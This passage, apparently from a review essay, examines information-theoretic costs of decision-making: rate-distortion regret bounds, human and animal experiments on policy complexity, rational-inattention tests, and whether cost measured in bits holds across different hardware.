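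That last result can't be optimal, because always playing the best-looking machine also uses no information and earns 1 on average, while a uniform choice earns 0. The iteration probably stopped too soon. When the price of information is very high, each round of step 2 multiplies the odds of the best machine over the middle one by only about e^{1/price}. At a price of 10,000, a hundred rounds leave the odds at 1.01 to 1, close to the uniform starting point. The slow convergence in Leibfried and Grau-Moya's bound has the same cause. At a very high price, a converged agent would immediately settle on the option that looked best at the start and never explore.

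### The regret bound

Regret is the reward an agent loses, over all its episodes, by not having known the best policy from the start. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys the regret results for Markov decision processes. The learning target is a simplified environment. Its distortion is the largest squared difference, over all states, actions and time steps, between optimal action values in the real environment and in the simplified one. A robot therefore does not need a near-perfect model of physics, provided the errors don't change the values of its actions. In each episode the agent samples a simplified environment, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for it.

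Over K episodes of H steps, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

R(D) is the number of nats needed to learn a simplified environment with average distortion at most D. Γ is a finite constant that reflects how much regret the agent may incur for each nat it gains. The left-hand term is the regret from learning, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The right-hand term is the regret from aiming for an approximation, which the agent incurs in every episode.

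Suppose Γ is 1, the exact environment takes 10,000 nats to learn, and a simplified one takes 100 nats but may reduce reward by 0.01 units per episode. After 10,000 episodes, the bound is 10,000 for the exact target and 1,100 for the simplified one. The exact target's bound becomes the smaller one only after 81 million episodes. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the simplified learner does better, but they show why the right target depends on how many episodes the agent has.

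The algorithm behind this bound requires a good plan for each sampled environment, which is impractical at scale. Arumugam, Kumar and colleagues avoid this planning by keeping a distribution over the optimal action values Q* instead of over environments. In each state, the agent runs the Blahut-Arimoto step on samples of Q* for that state alone. It is penalised for the information its action reveals about Q*, but not for observing the state. In simple experiments, one algorithm produced a range of good-enough policies as the weight of this penalty varied. At some weights, it found optimal behaviour with less exploration than the same agent without the penalty.

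So the penalty can help exploration even when an agent has enough capacity to follow the best policy. The penalties in soft Q-learning and MIRACLE do not help in this way. They make an agent's choices more or less random according to its estimated values, but ignore how much evidence supports those estimates. If two actions have the same estimated value, soft Q-learning gives them equal probability whether the agent has tried each one once or a million times. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues point out that methods of this kind have no principled way to explore.

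### A limit on learning or a limit on choosing

With Mark Ho and Noah Goodman, who study human cognition, Arumugam and Van Roy offer the theory as an account of limited minds. In the usual Bayesian model, a person forms beliefs and then acts on them without losing any information. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues put a channel of limited capacity between the beliefs and the choice, and assume that the choice takes more mental effort the more closely it depends on the beliefs. In the main version, forming the beliefs is still exact and takes no effort. In the journal version, Arumugam and colleagues describe the strength of this dependence as the number of bits that the agent still has to acquire, and identify time as the scarce resource.

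These descriptions fit different limits. If time to learn is scarce, the agent should run fewer experiments. If the capacity to turn beliefs into actions is scarce, more experiments won't help a person who already knows the answer but can't make full use of it. The mathematics fits the learning limit more closely, because I(E;Ã) falls to zero once the agent is certain about its environment, and from then on it can act perfectly with no information cost. Policy complexity doesn't fall to zero with experience, because the best action still depends on the current state, as when a commuter who knows when to carry an umbrella still has to check the sky.

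A limit on learning time predicts that people will settle early on options that are good enough, but make no systematic errors once a task is thoroughly familiar. A limit on capacity per choice predicts that errors will persist after long practice and be more frequent when the task requires finer distinctions between states.

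## Tests on people and animals

A limit on learning and a limit on choosing predict different errors after long practice. The main experiments on people lasted about half an hour, too short to separate the two. They test something more basic, which is whether choices follow the pattern that a price or a limit on policy complexity would produce:

- Rewards should lie close to the task's trade-off curve.
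- People should lean towards the actions they take most often, a tendency that psychologists call perseveration. Under the exponential policy, a person who presses one key three times as often as another should favour it three to one even when neither is better. The standard softmax rule of reinforcement learning gives even odds.
- Errors should increase when a task needs more bits than the person can use.
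- Responses should be slower when the policy is more complex. This prediction needs the extra assumption that the brain decodes actions from a compressed code at a steady number of bits per second.

### Three pictures and three keys

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman tested these predictions on 200 online participants in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. On each trial, a participant saw one of three pictures, had two seconds to press one of three keys, and then learned whether the press earned a point. Each of three tasks compared a control condition with a changed one. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Values near 0.2 are small and values near 0.8 are large.

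| Change from the control condition | Policy complexity | Reward | Response time | Lean towards the common key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appears on 60% of trials | No clear change | Higher, 0.34 | Shorter, 0.36 | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rarer pictures |
| One key is correct for all three pictures | Lower, 0.20 | Higher, 0.89 | Shorter, 0.50 | 0.31 and 0.34 for the two pictures with a second correct key |
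| One second to respond instead of two | Lower, 0.50 | Lower, 0.49 | Shorter, 0.88 | 0.32 for the picture that needs a different key |

In the first task, participants saw the common picture 90 times and each rare picture 30 times, so extra practice alone could have increased their average reward. Their mistakes are better evidence, because when they got a rare picture wrong, they chose the key that was correct for the common picture more often than the other wrong key, although both gave the same reward.

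In the second task, pressing the shared key every time would have earned the full reward with zero bits. An agent that knew the rewards would do so however much weight it gave to saving bits. Participants leaned towards the shared key, as predicted, but their policy complexity was only slightly lower than in the control condition and far above the optimum. They had to discover the rewards by trial and error, and someone who has found a key that works for a picture has little reason to try another.

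Two of the three pictures had the same correct key. Under time pressure, with one second to respond, participants wrongly pressed that key more often for the third picture, but they did not make more mistakes on the other two.

Lai and Gershman then fitted eight models to each person's choices and response times. Five of them penalise policy complexity. The others are two versions of standard reinforcement learning and a model that combines slow reinforcement learning with a fast working memory, which holds a few items and forgets them. The penalised models fitted better, and only they produce the lean towards the common key. But the rival models also explain response times differently, with the possible actions racing to a threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The data also weren't enough to determine which of the five penalised models is right.

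Participants' policy complexity was about the same in the three control conditions, and individual scores correlated between tasks at 0.43 to 0.57. This could reflect each person's capacity or the effort each person chose to make. Most participants fell below the trade-off curve, which Lai and Gershman attribute to other errors and biases, possibly including motor habits.

### Response times

Lai and Gershman predict response times by assuming that the brain gives common actions short codewords and reads them one bit at a time. A response should then take longer the more the current policy π(a|s) favours the chosen action compared with the default p(a), as measured by log[π(a|s)/p(a)]. Their formula adds a term for how undecided the policy is, because responses sped up during learning even where policy complexity rose.

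People with more complex policies were slower in every task, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The rival models predict the opposite. But people who hurry also press keys carelessly, which lowers policy complexity, so differences in effort between people could produce the same correlation.

People respond more slowly when a task has more possible stimuli, and this older finding provides a sharper test. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, participants identified either six colours and four shapes or four colours and six shapes. Two of the colours and two of the shapes appeared equally often and equally recently. Correct responses to these stimuli should have the same codeword length in the larger and smaller sets, so Lai and Gershman's formula predicts no difference in speed. Participants were still 52 milliseconds slower with the larger set.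 The experimenters attribute this to memory, where more competing associations slow retrieval of the right one.

All these tasks involve single choices. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) extends the prediction to sequences of choices. Wu and Sims simulate an agent that learns to cross a grid with dangerous squares, and they set its response time in each square to a constant plus the divergence of its policy there from its default policy. With a heavy penalty on information, the agent responds quickly almost everywhere but remains slow beside a hole or along a cliff edge, where a wrong step would lose a lot of reward. They have no human data to test this prediction.

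### Six pictures and a safe key

With only three keys, people don't need to leave any out. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Shuze Liu and Gershman gave participants seven keys and showed them six pictures. Six of the keys were each correct for one picture, earning 1 point for that picture and losing 0.18 for any other. The seventh key always earned 0.2. Participants had 2 seconds, 1 second or half a second to respond, depending on the block, and lost a point if they were late. Liu and Gershman showed them the correct pairings in advance, so they didn't have to learn them by trial and error.

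A participant who always presses the safe key earns 0.2 and uses no information. One who answers three of the pictures correctly and presses the safe key for the others would earn 0.6 and use 1.79 bits. With the same 1.79 bits, a participant who used all six picture keys and spread the mistakes evenly could earn 0.86. Leaving out options therefore reduces earnings beyond the reduction caused by the limit on bits.

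Under shorter deadlines, participants used fewer keys and simpler policies, and they pressed the safe key more often. Response times were about 0.27 seconds longer for each additional bit of policy complexity. Once Liu and Gershman accounted for policy complexity, the number of keys used had only a small effect on speed, and that effect was not statistically significant under a stricter definition of which keys counted as used.

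Liu and Gershman recruited 101 people and left out 26 who had missed at least 20 deadlines. Those 26 may be the people most limited by time. Of the other 75, 13 formed a cluster who used six or seven keys, had simple policies and earned less than the safe key alone would have given them. A limit on bits can't explain this, because always pressing the safe key requires no bits. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants had inaccurate memories of what each key paid. In their simulations, adding noise to the values produced similar losses, and considering more keys sometimes made the losses larger.

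### Schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia often earn less reward in learning tasks. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) reanalyzes existing data to separate two possible reasons. Patients may use fewer bits of information, but as efficiently as other people, which would put them at a different point on the same reward-complexity curve. Or they may get less reward from the same number of bits.

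The data came from 49 patients and 36 healthy people matched for age, gender, race and parental education. They learned which of three keys was correct for each picture in sets of two to six pictures. Patients had simpler policies on average. Both groups fell below the optimal curve, patients further than healthy people. But when Gershman and Lai fitted empirical curves to the results, a single curve described both groups better than two separate ones, after a penalty for the extra parameters. At a given policy complexity, patients therefore did about as well as healthy people. Gershman and Lai conclude that patients' apparent insensitivity to reward may partly be a reasonable trade-off, which would matter for deciding whether to treat it.

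Everyone earned less with larger sets of pictures, while policy complexity showed no steady trend. Gershman and Lai interpret this as a fixed resource spread over more pictures, but a fixed number of bits doesn't fully explain it. The agent only has to choose among three keys, so if the correct keys are evenly distributed, a perfect score takes 1.58 bits with either three or six pictures, and the two tasks have the same trade-off curve.

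The gap below the curve also grew with the size of the set, and all-or-nothing memory would produce such a gap. Suppose a person remembers the keys for three pictures and guesses for the rest. With three pictures, the person is always right. With six, the person is right 67% of the time and uses 0.79 bits, enough for 84% accuracy if the errors were evenly spread. But all-or-nothing memory would also halve policy complexity as the set grew from three to six pictures, and the participants' policy complexity did not halve.

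Gershman and Lai explain the gap through learning, using an actor-critic model that subtracts a penalty for information from the reward. People whose fitted actor learned faster fell further below the curve, and patients had faster-learning actors and a lower β. A version without the penalty fitted much worse. However, the model learned more slowly than people did, and it didn't reproduce the widening gap. Earlier studies had, if anything, found slower learning in schizophrenia, and Gershman and Lai call for more research before anyone relies on the opposite result.

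### Dopamine in mice

If a brain learns with a penalty on policy complexity, the penalty may be visible in its learning signals. Midbrain dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, predicted that this response would also fall with the information cost of the action:

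δ = r − V − log[π(a|s)/p(a)]

where r is the reward and V the expected reward. They analysed 55 sessions from five mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side and earn water. The patterns varied in contrast, which gave nine different stimuli, and in each block one side earned twice as much water as the other.

The mice's rewards were close to the trade-off curve, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. The mice also leaned towards whichever side they chose more often in that session, and a model whose policy included this bias fitted better than one without it. The dopamine response increased with the amount of water and decreased with the expected reward and the cost of the action. The effects of expected reward and action cost were about equally strong statistically.

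An action's policy cost is hard to separate from confidence. It is high when the mouse makes the choice it nearly always makes for that stimulus, which tends to happen when the pattern is easy to see and the mouse expects to be right. Gershman and Lak include expected reward in the regression, which removes this effect if the dopamine response is linear in expected reward. Policy cost also correlates with the amount of water at 0.53, but dropping the cost term made the fit clearly worse. Faint patterns are another problem, because a mouse that can't see a pattern lacks the information rather than choosing to ignore it. Gershman and Lak account for a little of this uncertainty by smoothing the values of neighbouring contrasts.

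### Reaching for targets

After someone repeats a movement many times, later movements drift towards it. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, derive this drift from the exponential policy. Let s be the direction of the target and a the direction of the reach, with a loss of ½(s − a)². Suppose the person's past reaches form a bell curve around a direction s₀, with a precision (the inverse of the variance) of ε. The optimal reaches then also form a bell curve, with mean

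(βs + εs₀) / (β + ε)

The drift is therefore a fixed share, ε/(β + ε), of the distance between the target and the usual direction. This share should be larger when β is small.

Deng and Haith propose that people have less capacity for controlling their non-dominant hand. They asked 28 participants to reach for seven targets spaced 20 degrees apart, with each hand in turn. After a baseline, the central target appeared on about 70% of trials. Reaches drifted towards the central target by 7.2% of the distance for the non-dominant hand and 3.9% for the dominant one, a statistically significant difference. For a target 60 degrees from the centre, the drift is about 4 degrees for the non-dominant hand and 2 for the dominant one. If ε is the same for both hands, β must be almost twice as large for the dominant hand. The formula also gives the variance of the reaches as 1/(β + ε), so the variance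 should be nearly twice as large for the non-dominant hand. This prediction is stricter than one that gives only the direction of a difference.

They also reanalysed data from 16 people who reached quickly in some blocks and slowly in others. People can correct a bad start during a slow reach, so a bad start matters less. Using a standard model of arm control, the researchers calculated that halving the duration makes an initial error matter 6.7 times as much. Slow reaches drifted about 3 degrees for a target at 30 degrees. From this, the formula predicts a drift of about half a degree for fast reaches, and in the data the drift disappeared.

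This result fits a penalty on each bit of information better than a fixed capacity, although Deng and Haith describe the limit as a capacity. With a fixed capacity, the drift should stay at 3 degrees whatever the stakes. It shrinks only if people use more bits when errors matter more. The Bayesian account, in which people combine what they see with a belief about where targets usually appear, doesn't predict an effect of speed either, at least in its simpler forms.

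### Paying for attention

Economists have tested whether people use more information when more is at stake. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed participants a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their action matched the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, but most people didn't.

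Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, report the pooled choices from a version in which 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red, with equal probability. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize. The last column shows what a penalty on mutual information predicts if β is set to match the highest stake:

| Chance of the prize for a correct answer | Correct answers | Predicted from mutual information |
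|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 51% |
| 40% | 71% | 61% |
| 70% | 72% | 69% |
| 95% | 75% | 75% |

People were more accurate when the stakes were higher, which rules out a fixed capacity. Caplin and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a test. A person with a fixed capacity could have used the attention from one problem in any other, so using the attention from another problem should never increase their earnings. In the 5% condition, participants earned an average of 3.34 points. They would have earned 3.55 with the attention they used in the 40% condition, so they had not used their full capacity.

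The same test rejects a fixed capacity at all four levels of difficulty when people judge which shape appears most often, and also when they count balls in another experiment. It doesn't reject one when people judge the size of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that more effort helps people count but does little to improve how precisely they see. In an experiment with equations, the evidence against a fixed capacity wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because people were already over 80% accurate at the lowest stake.

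### Where Shannon's cost fits and where it fails

A broader theory assumes only that people choose information sensibly given its cost, whatever form that cost takes. It requires them to use the information they have as well as possible, and to attend more closely when doing so earns them more. In Dean and Neligh's experiment on incentives, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either requirement, though Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the experiment was not a demanding test of the theory.

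Another of their experiments tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, and the data strongly supported it. The result is also evidence against models in which attention is fixed and only perceptions vary at random.

Mutual information, the specific cost that Shannon's theory supplies, did less well:

- It predicts too strong a response to incentives. In the table, accuracy should rise by 24 percentage points between the lowest and highest stakes, but it rises by 8. Pooling people who always count with people who never do could flatten the response, but Dean and Neligh found that individuals also typically respond too weakly. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* describes the same failure in an earlier experiment.
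- It predicts that people will be equally accurate in all states with the same payoffs. Dean and Neligh's participants were much better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the same answer was right and paid the same. Economists call this perceptual distance, and *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites its absence as a recent criticism of a cost that has otherwise had several predictive successes.
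- It predicts that a change in how often each state occurs won't affect how often each action turns out to be right, as long as people still use both actions. Here the evidence was mixed.

Of the several alternative models Dean and Neligh fitted, the best ones treat closer states as harder to distinguish, and replace mutual information with either a more flexible measure of uncertainty or a nonlinear function of mutual information. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), keeps this conclusion. The participants' behaviour was consistent with trading reward against information, but not at a constant rate per bit.

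### Estimating policy complexity

Comparing people with the trade-off curve requires an estimate of their policy complexity, and estimates from few trials are usually too high. Someone who presses keys at random will, by chance, press some keys more often for some pictures. If there are |S| pictures, |A| keys and N trials, the raw estimate for a random presser is on average about

(|S| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N) nats

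Estimating the information between pictures and key presses from a limited number of trials tends to give too high a value. The expected overestimate is only 0.03 bits for Lai and Gershman's experiment, which had three pictures, three keys and 90 trials, but about 0.2 bits for Liu and Gershman's, which had six pictures, seven keys and 96 trials. Overestimating someone's bits moves them to the right on the graph of reward against information, which makes them look further below the optimal curve.

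The researchers use Marcus Hutter's estimator, which starts from a prior over possible policies and updates it with the observed choices, so the result depends on the prior. Gershman and Lai gave each combination a weight of 0.1 of an imaginary trial. Liu and Gershman used 0.01, chosen so that no participant's reward would lie above the curve, which is the maximum the theory allows. This is a reasonable way to calibrate an estimator, but it means that the absence of points above the curve is no longer evidence for the theory. In the mouse experiment, a few sessions landed above the curve, which Gershman and Lak attribute to estimation noise.

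Performance close to the curve is also weaker evidence than it appears. When two states are equally likely and each has one correct action, anyone who makes mistakes equally often in both lies exactly on the curve, whatever causes the mistakes. The commuter who is wrong on one day in ten could have poor eyesight, a poor memory or a reluctance to process information. The bias towards common actions is stronger evidence, because uniform noise doesn't produce it.

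A fitted β has the same ambiguity. Suppose someone knows the right key every time but presses one of two keys at random on a fifth of trials. They are right 90% of the time, and their fitted β is 2.2, the same as for someone who makes as many errors because they are limiting how much information they process. Gershman and Lai checked their method by simulating people with known parameters and estimating those parameters from the simulated choices. The correlations between true and estimated values were between 0.43 and 0.89. In Lai and Gershman's study, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.94. Such checks show how well the fit works if the model is right, but they can't detect a cause of errors that the model leaves out.

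Changing the stakes can help separate these causes. A person who presses at random on a fifth of trials is right 90% of the time whatever the prize, while a person who trades off reward against information processing at a fixed rate per bit is right much more often when the prize is large. In the ball task, accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the prize became 19 times as valuable, a result between these two patterns.

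## Does the cost in bits hold whatever the hardware?

In the ball task, people traded reward against effort, but not at a constant rate per bit. Perhaps the brain is limited by time, energy or attention, and bits are only a proxy. Tishby and Polani prefer to work in bits because they consider the informational picture universal and general, and they expect modellers to add the constraints of a particular system afterwards. If they are right, researchers can compare an insect with a robot in bits without knowing how either works. Ortega and colleagues go further and assume that one number, β, can summarize every factor limiting an agent's deliberation.

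The claim combines three premises:

- **Bits set a minimum.** No device can carry out a policy while handling less information than its policy complexity.
- **Other resources rise with bits.** A policy with more bits also takes more time, energy or memory.
- **One price is enough.** The same 1/β per nat converts information into lost utility everywhere.

The minimum number of bits a policy needs is enough to show what no agent can do. Ranking policies by difficulty also requires assuming that policies with higher minimums use more of other resources. Deriving the exponential policy, with its exact error rates, requires assuming that every bit trades off against reward at the same rate.

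### The minimum and the single choice

The minimum holds for any hardware because the state can affect the action only through whatever lies between the agent's senses and its muscles. If that device can be in n distinguishable conditions, it carries at most log₂ n bits about the state, and later processing can't add any. A cube player whose memory could take on far fewer than 2⁶⁵ patterns couldn't solve every cube blindfolded, whether the memory consisted of neurons or knots in a string. When an agent can reuse what it remembers, as in the example of the coin that stays in view, the minimum applies only to the new information it takes in.

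This minimum is a good measure of cost only if agents can get close to it. Shannon's theorems show that they can when they encode long blocks of messages together, but the commuter decides about one day at a time. Suppose she is back in the town where it rains on half of all days, and her eyes can send her hand only whole yes/no signals. Being right on 90% of days has a policy complexity of 0.53 bits. She can achieve this by checking the sky on four days out of five and guessing on the fifth, which takes an average of 0.8 signals a day. No day-by-day method takes fewer, because she can toss any coins she needs in advance, and then her action on a given day either depends on the weather, which takes a full signal, or doesn't.

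If she could see a whole week's weather at once, she could use a code that Richard Hamming devised. It has 16 seven-day patterns, chosen so that every possible week differs from one of them on at most one day. Four signals identify the nearest pattern, which works out to 0.57 signals a day, and following that pattern makes her right on 87.5% of days. Working day by day, she would need 0.75 signals a day for the same accuracy. Shannon's minimum for that accuracy is 0.46.

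The gap also changes her best behaviour. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 and a signal carries the usual penalty for one bit, ln 2/β. If she codes each day separately, each signal raises her expected reward by half a unit before the penalty. She should therefore check the sky every day if β is above ln 4, or 1.39, and never if it is below. Under the exponential policy, she is right on 80% of days at that threshold and on 95% at β = 3, where the day-by-day commuter makes no mistakes. An agent that codes in blocks should make errors gradually less often as the penalty falls, but one that sends a whole signal about each choice should switch abruptly from never checking to always checking.

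Tishby and Polani answer the problem of short tasks in two ways, with endless restarts and with shared capacity, but only shared capacity avoids delay. Restarting makes the sequence longer but doesn't let the agent wait. A commuter who has to leave home on Monday before she sees Tuesday's sky can't use the weekly code, however many weeks follow. Seven commuters in seven cities could send their skies through one exchange on the same morning, and a brain that controls many muscles at once might do something similar. But the exchange has to receive all seven skies and find the nearest pattern, and policy complexity doesn't include that work.

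Some hardware does reach the minimum on a single choice. Suppose the nerve between the commuter's eyes and hand garbles one signal in ten at random, which gives it a capacity of 0.53 bits per signal. If it passes on the weather with no code and no delay, she is right 90% of the time. Information theorists call such a channel matched to its source, and Tishby and Polani use the same idea to describe a perfectly adapted environment.

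The match disappears if she moves to the dry town, where it rains on one day in ten. The weather there has an entropy of 0.47 bits per day, which is less than the nerve's capacity, so she could be right almost every day if the nerve encoded long blocks of days together. If it signals each day separately, half of the "rain" signals she receives are errors on dry days, and she does no better than if she always left the umbrella at home, which is right 90% of the time. The minimum still holds, but how close she gets to it depends on whether the noise in her hardware suits the task.

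### One bit that nobody can compute

A cryptographic hash function scrambles a string of bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Suppose an agent sees the scrambled version of a random 512-bit string and earns a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the original contained an odd number of ones. Suppose also that the function never gives two strings the same result, so there is only one right answer.

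The problem is fully observed, because what the agent sees determines the original string. The right answer carries one bit, the same as a perfect umbrella habit. At β = 3, the exponential policy answers correctly 95% of the time. An actual agent would be right about half the time, because the obvious method is to try strings until one fits, which could take up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, tries. A table of all the answers in order would reduce the work to about 512 steps, but the table would have 2⁵¹² entries. Searching and using the table give the same policy, and therefore the same policy complexity.

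Copying out the scrambled string, on the other hand, has a policy complexity of 512 bits, and a photocopier can do it.

Adjusting β can't fix this, as the following example shows. A lock has a random 50-bit password. One version shows the password on a screen, and the other shows it after a one-to-one scrambling that is hard to undo. The free energy depends only on how often each state occurs and the reward for each action in each state. Scrambling only renames the states, so for any β the theory predicts the same success rate for both locks.

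Suppose two machines each have an hour to find a password among about 10¹⁵ possibilities, or 50 bits. One tries a million passwords per second and the other a trillion. The fast machine can try them all in 19 minutes. The slow one would need 36 years, so its chance of finding the password within the hour is about three in a million. An analyst could describe the slow machine's performance with β = 22, if finding the password is worth 1. But at β = 22 the machine should also fail almost every time when the password is in plain view, even though any machine can copy 50 bits.

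Cases without cryptography show a milder version of the problem. Engh observes that the standard cost measures how much the agent's final message reveals and omits the work of learning the information behind it. In his health insurance example, plan A covers surgery and plan B covers drugs, or the reverse, and the consumer will need either surgery or drugs. If all four combinations are equally likely, the recommendation "take A" carries one bit about the combination but reveals nothing about her health alone or the plans alone. But the adviser had to learn one bit about each. If the consumer had already known her health, the adviser would have needed to learn only one bit, and the recommendation would still have carried one.

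Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relation between information constraints and computing time or memory is unknown. They developed their theory for large sets of options with no structure to exploit, such as a heap of straws in which the agent is looking for the longest one. Even there, the number of evaluations isn't proportional to the number of bits, as in the example of the thousand closed boxes.

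### Fifty bits that open a million

Bits can also be a poor guide to what an agent can achieve. Suppose the lock guards a line that can carry a million-bit message, and the agent has one attempt at the 50-bit password. If the agent knows the password, it delivers all million bits. If it has to guess, its chance of getting through is one in 2⁵⁰, so it delivers about a billionth of a bit on average.

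One can measure an agent's influence on the world by giving it a random goal and counting the bits of information the outcome gives about that goal. In this example, observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of influence, which refutes the plausible conjecture that observing N more bits can add at most N bits of influence.

The value of partly knowing the password starts very small and doubles with each further bit. An agent that knows 40 of the 50 bits delivers about 1,000 bits on average, and one that knows 49 delivers half a million. The trade-off curve is still concave, with diminishing returns, because a budget of mutual information is an average over attempts. An agent with an average of one bit per attempt can look up the whole password on one attempt in fifty and guess on the others, which gives it a 2% chance of getting through. The best policy with that budget has a 2.3% chance.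 An agent that receives exactly one yes/no answer on every attempt gets through once in 2⁴⁹ attempts. The difference between limiting the average and limiting each choice is much larger here than it was for the commuter.

The lock example is consistent with the mathematics of the trade-off curve, because the curve takes the utility of each action as given and opening the line is worth a lot. It does show that an agent with low policy complexity need not be weak. The hash example is consistent with the minimum number of bits, since no machine can answer the question correctly without at least one bit passing from what it sees to what it does. But it shows that the number of bits doesn't determine how much time and memory the machine needs.

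### Which assumption leads to Shannon's measure

Gottwald and Braun's theory allows the cost of deliberation to differ between machines. It requires only that the cost rise whenever deliberation moves probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, so it covers both an agent that checks options one by one and an agent that can discard half of a sorted list at each comparison.

Their requirement does not rank every pair of policies. Suppose the default gives three options equal probability. No series of elementary steps leads from the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), or back. The sum of the squared probabilities is higher for the first policy (0.375 versus 0.36), but the sum of their inverse squares is higher for the second (37.5 versus 36). Both sums are legitimate costs, so two machines with these different costs would differ in which policy takes more deliberation.

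To handle an uneven default, Gottwald and Braun split each option into a number of equal tickets proportional to its default probability. If the default probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the options get one, three and two tickets. A policy that follows the default gives all six tickets the same probability, and deliberation makes their probabilities unequal.

Gottwald and Braun prove that if the task and the default stay fixed, raising β increases the cost of the exponential policy under every cost function that satisfies their requirement. This partly supports the idea that other resources rise with bits. Even the hash task fits, since a searcher must try more strings to be right more often. The difficulty is that the result covers one task at a time, so it doesn't show that a bit requires the same resources in the hash task as in the umbrella task.

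Shannon's measure follows only if costs also add up when an agent narrows its options in stages, as Ortega and colleagues require. Gottwald and Braun show that multiples of the KL divergence are the only costs in their theory with this property. To see what the assumption excludes, compare the KL divergence with the Pearson divergence, which is Σ_a π(a)²/q(a) − 1 for a policy π and a default q. The table gives the cost of narrowing N equally likely options down to one:

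| Options | KL, in bits, at once or by halves | Pearson, at once | Pearson, by halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 10 |

The Pearson cost describes the search through closed boxes, where an agent that forgets its attempts opens 1,023 wrong boxes on average before it finds the prize. The KL cost describes the search through the dictionary, where the reader can rule out half the remaining entries at each step.

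The Pearson divergence is one of the f-divergences, a large family of costs for which Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting a decision into stages never raises the total. They suggest that the KL divergence is the part of any cost that no better procedure can remove. If so, the cost in bits would be a minimum for computation as well as for communication. They leave open the conditions under which a cost equals a multiple of the KL divergence plus a term that is never negative.

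### Other costs, and what each one repairs

An f-divergence measures how far a policy is from its default by Σ_a q(a) f(π(a)/q(a)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice of f affects the agent's behaviour as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0 and the default chooses each with probability 1/2. With the KL divergence, the agent chooses the better option with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), so it still makes mistakes at any finite β. More generally, it never completely rules out an option that its default includes. With the Pearson divergence, the probability is 1/2 + β/8, which reaches 1 at β = 4, so the agent can rule out the worse option.

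Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, drops the assumption that the cost is the KL divergence. He treats f as a property of each learner and shows how to estimate it from behaviour. The main experiment needs no knowledge of β. The experimenter multiplies all the losses by a factor t, lets the agent respond, and records the average loss L(t) on the original scale. After repeating this for many values of t between 0 and 1, the experimenter measures the area under the curve. For an agent that trades off loss against a cost of this kind,

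area under L(t) from 0 to 1 = L(1) + (1/β) × information used

In the commuter's old town, if a wrong choice loses one unit and β = 3, she chooses wrongly on 4.7% of days, so L(1) is 0.047. The area under L from 0 to 1 is 0.215. The difference, 0.167, is the information term, which is the 0.50 nats she uses multiplied by a third of a unit per nat.

The method also helps distinguish careless errors from a limit on information, a problem that the experiments on people left open. The person who knows the right key but presses at random on a fifth of trials has a loss of 0.1 at any stakes. The area is then also 0.1, so the estimated cost of information is zero, as it should be.

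Ortega tests the procedure on a small neural network and on a standard statistical method for fitting curves. He warns that the estimates describe a single trade-off only as long as f stays the same, and that changing a learner's architecture or optimiser may change f. So this version of the theory can describe many kinds of hardware, but an analyst has to run the experiments on each one. The method also assumes that the agent's cost has this form, and it would still produce an area for an agent that satisfies no such trade-off.

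Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, object that the KL divergence ignores how close actions are to one another. Suppose a person by default always gives 20 tokens to a shared pot. Giving 21 is a much smaller change than giving none, but the KL divergence is infinite for both because the default gives each zero probability. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability times the distance it moves. It is 1 for giving 21 tokens and 20 for giving none.

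They illustrate the idea with data from a game in which four players each receive 40 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players share it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, and a selfish player would contribute nothing. Contributions drifted towards zero over 20 rounds, but most players changed theirs by fewer than five tokens at a time, both up and down.

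A cost based on distance can produce such a drift. If moving d tokens away from last round's contribution has a penalty of 0.1 × d², and a selfish player gains 0.6 × d by contributing d fewer tokens, the best choice is to contribute three fewer tokens each round. If the penalty were proportional to d instead, the player would either stay put or go straight to zero. Neither penalty explains the increases. They also don't make the player's choices random, because the player moves each piece of default probability to whichever action is best for it. Evans and colleagues measure the distances in the data but don't test whether a Wasserstein penalty predicts people's choices.

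The infinite values are also less of a problem for mutual information than for a fixed default. An agent's average behaviour includes every action it takes, so its divergence from that average is finite. Mutual information still does not account for the distance between actions, and Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiments showed that the same limitation applies to states.

Engh's separate charges address the health-plan problem. In the notation used here, the cost is

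(η/β) I(A; menu and state) + ((1 − η)/β) I(menu; state | A)

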